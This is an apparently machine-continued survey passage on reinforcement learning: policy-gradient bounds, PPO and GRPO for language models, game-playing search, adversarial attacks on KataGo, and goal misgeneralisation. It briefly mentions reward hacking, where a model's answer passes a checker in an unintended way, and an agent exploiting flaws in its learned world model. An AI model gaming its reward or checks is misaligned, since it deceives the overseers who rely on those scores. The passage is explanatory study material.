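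These proofs do not extend easily beyond tables. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that earlier work had left open whether the ordinary softmax method reaches the optimum with linear features, even when those features can represent the rewards exactly.

The coverage problem from deep Q-learning also applies to an agent's starting states. An inequality in Cen and Chi's survey implies that if a starting state is 100 times as common in deployment as in training, the average shortfall can be up to 100 times as large.

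### A guarantee for larger steps

The gradient gives the direction of an update but not how large a step is safe. To predict the effect of a larger update, Schulman and colleagues replace the new policy's state visits in the identity above with the old policy's. The agent can estimate the resulting surrogate from data it already has.

In the two-state task from the first section, suppose the old policy always stays in A, for a return of 10 at γ = 0.9. The advantage of "go" is 18 − 10 = 8, and the old policy makes 10 discounted visits to A. If the new policy goes with probability p, the surrogate estimate of its return is 10 + 80p. This estimate is accurate for small p but far too high for large p, because it multiplies the advantage of leaving A by 10 visits, although the agent can leave only once.

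Schulman and colleagues prove a lower bound on the actual return:

new return ≥ surrogate − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² × α²

ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and α is the largest probability that the update shifts between actions in any state. In the example, ε is 8 and α equals p, so the penalty is 2,880p².

| Probability of "go" | Surrogate | Actual return | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
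| 0.01 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 14.2 | −10.8 |
| 1 | 90 | 18 | −2,790 |

Going every time is the best policy, but the bound isn't enough to prove it. The largest improvement it guarantees in one update is 0.56, at a probability of going of about 1.4%.

The bound is more familiar in terms of the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same:

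new return ≥ surrogate − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² × largest KL divergence in any state

At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the divergence by about 39,600ε. In practice, updates often have a divergence of around 0.01, which makes the penalty 396ε. Such an update shifts at most about 7% of the probability in any state, so it can raise the surrogate by at most about 14ε. The bound therefore never guarantees that an update of this size is an improvement. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) halves the penalty by using a sharper relation between α and the divergence, but 198ε is still far more than 14ε.

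The version with α is less strict, but at γ = 0.99 it can still guarantee an improvement only if the update shifts less than about 0.5% of the probability in every state. The guaranteed gain per update is then at most about 0.25ε. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that with the penalty their theory recommends, "the step sizes would be very small".

### What TRPO relaxes and PPO replaces

Their practical method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), therefore departs from the theorem. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, 0.01 in their experiments. The limit applies to the average divergence over visited states instead of the largest divergence in any state, and the method does not account for errors in the estimated advantages.

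Using the average divergence matters for safety because it can hide a large change in a single state. An average of 0.01 allows a divergence of 10 in one state out of a thousand, with no change in the others. If the old policy always braked in that state, the new one could brake only once in 22,000 visits. Measuring the largest divergence would reveal the change, but Schulman and colleagues could compute it only for a simple pole-balancing task.

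*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) recovers a weaker guarantee for updates with an average limit, bounding how much worse the new policy can be if the agent solves the update problem exactly. For a limit of δ, the return falls by at most √(2δ) × γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying that advantage is about 1,400. With rewards between −1 and 1, the return can never fall by more than 200, so the bound is informative only when the largest expected advantage is below about 0.14.

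Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is simpler to run. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced TRPO's limit with a change to the objective. For each recorded action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 10% and turned out well, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 12%. If it turned out badly, there is no further reward for going below 8%. This lets the agent reuse each batch of data for several rounds of updates with less risk of a destructive change.

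Scores on seven simulated robot tasks were rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping scored 0.82, the best KL penalty scored 0.74, and using neither scored −0.39 because the agents for one task ended up much worse than random. These scores are averages over only three training runs per task. PPO has no improvement theorem of its own, and clipping removes the incentive to change the policy beyond a set limit but does not prevent larger changes.

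### How far practice follows the theory

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested whether TRPO and PPO agents work for the reasons the theory gives. They compared the gradient estimated from 2,000 steps, a typical batch, with one estimated from 10 million steps. The two often pointed in quite different directions, and their correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The estimates were worse on harder tasks and later in training, yet the agents kept improving.

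The critics were also inaccurate. They fitted their own training targets well, but on a simulated walking task their value estimates were off by about 50%. They still helped, since agents trained without a critic scored almost ten times lower. Later in training, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. A much larger batch mostly corrected this for TRPO but not for PPO. An assessor therefore can't accept a rising surrogate as evidence that the agent is improving.

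*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) found that PPO does not keep the probability ratios within the clipping range. All ratios start at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first update on each batch, which can already move ratios outside the range. Once a ratio passes the limit in the direction that improves the objective, its gradient is zero, so the objective does not push it back. The average KL divergence still stayed small in the paper's experiments.

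They also listed nine details in the standard PPO code that its paper barely mentions, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They then trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and task:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with code details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
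| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the code details to TRPO mattered more than switching from TRPO to PPO. PPO also did reasonably well without clipping, whereas it had scored −0.39 without clipping in 2017. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the code details for the version without clipping, which probably explains much of the difference.

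One of these details is clipping rewards to a preset range, often −10 to 10, much as DQN did with Atari scores. Clipping can shrink a large penalty for a crash, so an assessor has to read the training code as well as the stated reward.

### Table tennis, drone racing and fusion plasma

Despite the missing guarantees, actor-critic methods have produced some of the best results in physical control. The table-tennis robot Ace can return balls at up to 19.6 metres per second, according to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*. Its cameras take 10.2 milliseconds to locate the ball, which can move about 20 centimetres in that time. Sony AI trained its control policy in simulation, starting from shots recorded in human play.

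According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, the critic receives simulator information that the real robot would not have, while the actor receives only realistic sensor readings. This is possible because the robot needs only the actor during a match. In the version that played in 2026, the actor has about 4.5 million weights and the critic about 51.5 million.

*Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, Sony's table tennis robot, and its first official matches in April 2025. Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained for 20 hours a week on average (Walia, 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*). It lost both matches against professionals but won one game. In December 2025 it won one of two matches against professionals (Gizmodo,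 *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*).

Between February and April 2026, Ace faced eight professionals and won at least one match against seven of them. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists these results:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 | 100% |
| Kihara | 13 | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32 | 75%, then 100% in a second session |
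| Ryuzaki | 99 | 33% |
| Okano | 179 | 100% |
| Nagao | 195 | 100% |
| Igarashi | 211 | 50% |
| Ono | 296 | 0% |

Hirano thought that Ace could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th among men, whose stronger serves and shots could break through its defence. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without external umpires, and the players had little or no experience of Ace. The results show that Ace can beat professionals, but not how it would do against opponents who had studied it.

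The larger networks' contribution is also unclear. They substantially raised the reward in simulation, but Sony AI also improved the motors, cameras, physics models and training shots, and added a reward for moving into position early. Ace's serves came from a separate search method, not reinforcement learning.

Elia Kaufmann and colleagues used PPO to train Swift, a drone-racing system they described in *Nature* in 2023. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four involved a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate.

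Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a different actor-critic method to control the plasma in a tokamak, a magnetic fusion device. Their policy, published in 2022, set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets. They trained it in a simulator and used the critic only during training, as with Ace.

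A stability proof would show that a system returns to its intended state after any disturbance within stated limits. Sony AI's accounts of Ace describe no such proof, and the published evidence for Swift and the tokamak controller consists of simulations and physical trials. Cen and Chi survey proofs that policy gradients find the best controller for linear systems with quadratic costs. A racket hitting a spinning ball does not fit those assumptions, so the evidence for Ace comes from matches.

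### Language models as policies

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. Each action appends a token to the state, so the transitions are known and deterministic. The policy is the model, and the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

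An untrained policy would almost never find a good answer in such a task. Reinforcement learning works here because the model has already learned from human text, so good answers have a reasonable probability from the start.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used PPO to train GPT-3 models to score well on such a reward model. Human raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

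The reward model is only reliable for text similar to its training data, so developers subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model. This differs from a trust region, which limits the change in a single update, because the penalty discourages the total change over training. For an exact optimiser, the end point has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

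With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7.4. The formula gives the distribution of answers that ideal training would produce. Actual training stops earlier and uses noisy gradients, so it may produce a different distribution.

For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so no reward model is needed. Such verifiable rewards became central to training models that reason step by step. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Zhihong Shao and colleagues also removed the critic, which for a large language model can be as big as the policy. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage from the group:

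A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in a wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces any mistaken steps in a correct answer along with the good ones. If the eight answers are all wrong or all correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight contain a correct answer.

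In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and the right format, raised a model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. A model rewarded for correct final answers can still cheat, because the program checking them may accept an answer reached in an unintended way.

### Collapse and drift

Without a critic there is no bootstrapping, so value estimates can't diverge as they can in DQN. But the policy can still collapse, for example by becoming so certain of its choices that it stops exploring. Ganqu Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that the randomness of reasoning models dropped sharply early in training, and that improvement levelled off as the randomness ran out. This resembles the slow convergence that Li and colleagues proved for tabular policies, where an action with almost no probability receives almost no gradient.

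Clipping also slows the recovery of rare tokens. If a token's probability can grow by at most 20% per batch, it takes at least 35 batches to rise from 0.1% to 50%.

Another form of collapse comes from off-policy data. Developers often generate answers with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. The answers may come from slightly older weights, and even with identical weights the two programs can round numbers differently. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* therefore states the trust-region bound for two policies, one that generates the data and one that learns from it.

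Clipping each token's ratio separately does not limit the ratio for the whole answer, because small differences multiply across tokens. If the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of 2.7. At 1% per token, the factor is about 21,000.

In July 2025, Chujie Zheng and colleagues of the Qwen team reported that GRPO could cause irreversible collapse in very large models. The problem was worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. In one such model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer. Their alternative, group sequence policy optimization, clips one ratio for the whole answer, adjusted for its length.

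Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines tested how the rounding differences affected training in September 2025. When they ignored the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training stayed stable when they corrected for the mismatch by reweighting the data or made the two programs produce identical numbers. Penghui Qi and colleagues later traced much of the mismatch to a number format called BF16. Switching to FP16, which stores three more bits of precision, made training more stable.

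These remedies don't restore the guarantee of improvement. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies the TRPO bound to language-model agents and concludes that raising the surrogate improves the true return as long as the policy's deviation is limited. For long answers, the deviation would have to be tiny, because a discount of 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1,000 tokens, makes the penalty about 4 million ε times the largest divergence. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipping as only approximating a trust region.

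Rounding also affects tests of a finished model. He and colleagues gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. They traced the variation to calculations whose rounding depends on how many other requests the server is processing. To test the policy that users will get, an assessor should therefore use the same software and a similar server load, and repeat each prompt.

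## Search and self-play: average strength and worst-case losses

In the tasks so far, fixed probabilities determined what followed each action. In a two-player game, the outcome also depends on an opponent, who may choose the moves that hurt the agent most. Classical theory has a guarantee that holds against every possible opponent.

### The minimax guarantee

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the game is finite and the players take turns with nothing hidden, dynamic programming solves it by working backwards from the final positions, whose results are known. In each earlier position, the player to move picks the move that leads to the best result for them, assuming that the opponent will do the same. The result for the starting position is the value of the game. A policy that picks these moves is called a minimax policy, and it earns at least that value against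 any opponent.

For example, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones can take them all and win. With three left, either move lets the opponent win. Four and five are winning positions because the player can leave three, and six is a losing position because either move leaves four or five. The first player can win by taking one stone and then always leaving a multiple of three.

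When players move at the same time or hide information, a minimax policy may have to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, while any fixed choice loses every round to the right reply. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measure the distance from this ideal by exploitability:

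exploitability = ( max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ) / 2

J is the first player's expected return, and π₁ and π₂ are the agent's policies for the two seats. The formula gives the average return of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. If this average is zero, no opponent can do better than break even on average.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute a minimax policy for it. The programs that beat the best human players approximate such a policy, but their training does not bound their exploitability.

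### How AlphaZero works

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its network takes a position s and outputs a prior probability P(s, a) for each move a, along with a value that estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations, at every step taking the move with the highest

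Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value the search has found below that move, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried it. N(s) is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high prior and few tries. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the averages along the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training.

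After the search, the moves' shares of the simulations form a new policy, which is usually better than the prior because the search has looked ahead. The program plays a move from this policy, and the same network plays the other side. When the game ends, training shifts the prior towards the search's policy and the value towards the actual result. The updated network then plays the next games.

This loop approximates policy iteration. The search improves the policy, the results of the games evaluate it, and the network stores the improved policy and the evaluation. Exact policy iteration improves and evaluates the policy in every position, but AlphaZero does so only in positions that its own games reach. A finite search can also lead to a worse move than the policy would have chosen without it.

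With unlimited simulations, the search would try every move repeatedly, and its values would approach the minimax values. But this can take very long if the network gives a good move a low prior. Suppose c is 1, an untried move counts as 0, and the best-rated move has a value of 0.9. The search then first tries a move with a prior of 1% after about 8,300 simulations, and a move with a prior of 0.01% after about 81 million.

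### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out what follows each move. MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, learns a model instead. One network turns the observation into an internal state, a second predicts the next internal state and the reward for an action, and a third produces the prior and the value. Training makes the model match observed rewards, results and search policies, but doesn't require it to reconstruct the board or the screen. The internal states have no fixed meaning, so an assessor can't read the program's plan as a sequence of positions.

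Dreamer, the agent from the Atari comparison above, learns a model that also reconstructs its observations. Its actor and critic then train on imagined 15-step runs that start from states the agent has visited. Dreamer was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

For a model that is accurate everywhere, there is a reassuring bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them correctly, and for every state and action it puts at most a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next states. Its estimate of any policy's value is then off by at most

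γδ / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, that is 9.9 on a scale up to 100. A learned model has no such δ, because it is accurate only where it had data. A planner then adds to the error by favouring actions the model overestimates, as the maximum in Q-learning does.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the game Doom. The agent survived 2,086 of 2,100 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than random play. It had found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing. When the researchers made the model more random, these movements no longer worked reliably, and the agent survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

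Dreamer's short imagined runs limit how far errors can build up, and fresh data corrects the model where the agent goes. But the agent acts on an error before the data corrects it, which is a problem if the action does lasting harm. MuZero's prior also helps limit errors by keeping the search close to familiar play. Jinke He and colleagues found in 2023 that MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve on the policy MuZero has learned.

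### Results from AlphaGo to Stratego

Before 2016, Go programs had stayed at strong amateur level for years, and Plaat recalls that experts expected grandmaster play to take at least another decade.

| Year | Program and game | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo, Go | Human games, self-play, search | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, Go | Self-play, search | Beat the 2016 version 100–0 |
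| 2018 | AlphaZero, chess | Self-play, search | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against the program Stockfish |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | PPO in self-play | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Human games, then a league of agents | Ranked above 99.8% of players |
| 2020 | MuZero, board games and Atari | Self-play, search in a learned model | Matched AlphaZero without being given the rules for its search |
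| 2022 | DeepNash, Stratego | Regularised self-play | Reached the top three on an online platform |
| 2025 | Ataraxos, Stratego | Regularised self-play, search | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against the most decorated player |

Stratego is hard because each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, with more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which handles this with a belief network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The search plays out candidate moves against many of these predicted arrangements. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500th of DeepNash's compute cost.

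Its opponent, Pim Niemeijer, had three weeks to play the 20 games and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He also earned $100 for each win, so he had reason to look for weaknesses. The match is therefore a better test than most, but it included only 20 games against one person.

Even simpler methods are enough for some games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy gradients to train an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. It still lost about a quarter of the games in the first match and over a third in the second.

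The AlphaZero loop also works for mathematical proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, searches for proofs in the language Lean. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a proof step, and successful proofs become training data. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Lean checks every finished proof, while a Go program has no such checker for its moves. A blind spot in AlphaProof's network can therefore waste time but can't make a false proof pass. People only need to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

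### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program and learns much as AlphaZero does. A match in July 2026 gives an idea of its normal strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*), but he received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game to KataGo's 20 seconds per move. In the second game Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo little room to catch up.

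Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for KataGo's worst case instead. They trained a second network, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played all its training games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could query that network on any position but did not use its weights.

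The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, then passing as well and winning on points. It took 20 GPU-days to train (days on one V100 graphics processor) and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another.

The second adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, a defense that even amateurs see. But KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

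This cyclic adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far beyond human strength. When KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Giving it more than 600 simulations of its own did not help.

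People can learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an experienced Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine stones, although in ordinary play the world's best player needs a two-stone start against KataGo. Others repeated the attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Professionals had studied with KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this weakness before.

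### Three defences and their results

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

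In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary trained against each other in nine alternating rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch by self-play.

| Version attacked | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute, as share of the victim's |
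|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023, set positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, set positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, set positions | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, set positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, set positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
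| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All these adversaries used rings, with differences that look minor to a person. The compute figures include the training of the earlier adversaries that researchers started from. Wang and colleagues estimated that the first adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's compute is higher. The transformer's figure is so large because the transformer itself took only 563 GPU-days to train.

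Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. Against the December 2023 version with 512 simulations, their "gift" adversary won 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating positions forbade the capture.

The nine-round defence also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from. The defended program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary with no exposure to the intermediate rounds won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations, using 5% of the defended program's compute.

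In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) got better results, though in a narrower test, with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They had the cyclic adversary play from 24 openings that already contained rings. It won 23.9% of games against the mixed network and 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. However, they did not train a new adversary against their network, and the defences above also held until someone trained a new adversary against them.

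### Why self-play missed the rings

The stone game shows how such a gap can survive training. Suppose an agent has learned to win from seven stones and always takes one stone when it is losing. In self-play, the pile then always goes from 7 to 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0. The agent never has to move with four stones left, so its choice there may be wrong. If it would take two, it loses to any opponent who takes two stones from six. Taking two from six is no better than taking one, since both lose against a minimax policy, but it leads to a position the agent has never faced. More self-play games of the same kind would not correct the error, because they never reach that position.

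AlphaZero adds some randomness to its training games, which would soon fill this gap in a game of seven stones, but in Go random moves cover almost none of the possible positions. Self-play data come from games between two strong, nearly identical players, and such players rarely build rings around each other's dead stones. The search doesn't fill the gap either, because it takes its priors and values from the same network.

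The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. This is a clear exception to the pattern some researchers had argued for, that in games like Go stronger players increasingly beat all weaker ones. Theory had also offered some hope that self-play would prevent such losses, because idealised forms of it provably converge to an unexploitable policy.

KataGo's developer suspected that the cause was the convolutional design, which may lead the network to evaluate a group's safety using a local rule that fails on large rings. The transformer result is evidence against this being the main cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining one. But Wu and colleagues' convolutional network, which learned from a million human games instead of self-play, also failed. The more likely cause seems to be that rings are rare in any collection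 of sensible games, whoever plays them.

Missing data can't be the only cause, though. After training on many rings, KataGo still failed on rings of slightly different shapes, while a human beginner can learn the defence from one explanation.

### Did the attacks become harder?

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the follow-up work, concludes that the December 2023 version was harder to attack but that its defences were incomplete. There is good evidence that it was harder to attack. No later adversary matched the original's 72% win rate at 10 million simulations, and one trained against the nine-round version won only 4% of games once that version used 4,096 simulations. Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little compute. In the nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences.

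But the trend did not continue. KataGo's May 2024 version had five more months of training on set positions, including positions from the attacks on it, yet it lost more games than the December version at both search settings. The adversary that beat it started from an existing adversary and needed about 290 more GPU-days of training, less than 1% of KataGo's total. An attacker who can build on earlier attacks needs far less compute than the table suggests.

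How safe a program must be also depends on who might attack it. Making attacks harder helps against a casual opponent. Tseng and colleagues also set a stricter standard, that a program should not lose through blunders an ordinary player would avoid. None of the defended versions meets it, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

### Training for equilibrium directly

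Several older methods aim at a minimax policy from the start. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always trains against its latest self can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Fictitious play avoids this by training each new policy against the average of all earlier ones, and the average converges to a minimax policy. Double oracle trains each new policy against the best mixture of earlier ones. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. The poker program Libratus, which used CFR, beat champions in 2017 with very large bets. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that such bets were not then part of top-level play.

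These guarantees apply to the tabular case. With deep networks, each round of fictitious play or double oracle involves solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and the solution is only approximate. AlphaStar's league used a related approach in practice, with some agents trained only to exploit the main agents.

A cheaper idea is to regularise ordinary self-play. Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method, chooses the new policy π that maximises

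expected value − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

The first penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed random policy ρ, which damps the cycling, and the second limits the size of each step. Like an entropy bonus, the first penalty shifts the policy that training converges to, so α has to shrink over time, which Ataraxos does on a schedule. When Sokota and colleagues lowered α too quickly, the policy lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

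PPO similarly rewards randomness and limits the size of each step. Rudolph and colleagues therefore compared it with the specialised methods in five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, such as tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Over 7,000 training runs, the deep versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did no better than PPO and similar methods, and usually did worse. The evidence is limited because the researchers expected this result, tuned the methods themselves, used four games that resemble each other, and tested only one version of each specialised method. Still, in these games, methods whose tabular versions provably converge did not produce less exploitable networks than PPO.

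Nobody has shown that any of these methods would remove Go programs' weakness against rings of stones. In a game as large as Go, an assessor can only search for strategies that beat the program, and the best one found gives a lower bound on exploitability. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one of several search methods, MADRID, which looks for situations in which a program plays badly and needs no training. If such searches fail, the assessor can report which methods were tried and how much compute they used. The first search that succeeded against KataGo used 20 GPU-days, and by then the program had been public for years.

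## Behaviour in situations the agent was never trained on

KataGo failed in positions that its training games almost never reached. Researchers found these positions by training an opponent to look for them. An agent can also encounter unfamiliar situations without such an opponent, because people use it in an environment that differs from the one it was trained in.

### New states in a table and in a network

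A program that uses a table can easily detect new states. The exploration algorithm R-MAX counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. As *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) explains, it treats a state-action pair as known only after a set number of tries. Ordinary Q-learning keeps no counts, but a programmer can easily add them and make the agent stop, or call a person, whenever it enters a state with a count of zero.

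Unlike a table, a neural network has no empty entries for states it never encountered in training. It computes an action for any image, based on what that image has in common with earlier ones. It can give an action a probability of 99% in a state unlike anything in its training, because the probability measures how strongly the learned features favour the action, not how much experience supports it.

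Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that always lies next to a wall. Its value estimate is a weighted sum of two features, one for the wall and one for the coin. The wall's feature has strength 3 and the coin's has strength 1, because the wall fills more of the screen. Both weights start at zero, and each update changes them in proportion to these strengths. Learning stops at weights of 3 and 1, where the estimate is exact in every training level (3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10). If a new level has the coin and the wall in different places, the agent values the wall at 9 and the coin at 1, so it heads for the wall. More training on the old levels would not help, because the error there is already zero.

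### Incompetence and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. It may lose its competence and get stuck or act at random, or it may still act skilfully but pursue a different goal from the intended one, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs even though the training reward was correct, unlike failures in which the reward was wrong and the agent scores highly by doing something its designers did not want. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about a bad outcome, while an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents.

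"Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about what happens inside the network. To make the term testable, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a recorded run is more probable if it comes from an agent maximising some reward or from a fixed rule without a goal. If the run is more probable under the first explanation and earns little of the intended reward, they call it goal misgeneralisation.

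One method for estimating the probability that a policy's behaviour is goal-directed was tested in a small grid where every open square was a possible goal. The estimate was 99.99% for a policy that walked to the square where the goal used to be, and 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes too large for realistic tasks, so researchers usually have to propose a likely goal and test it.

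### CoinRun and three related tasks

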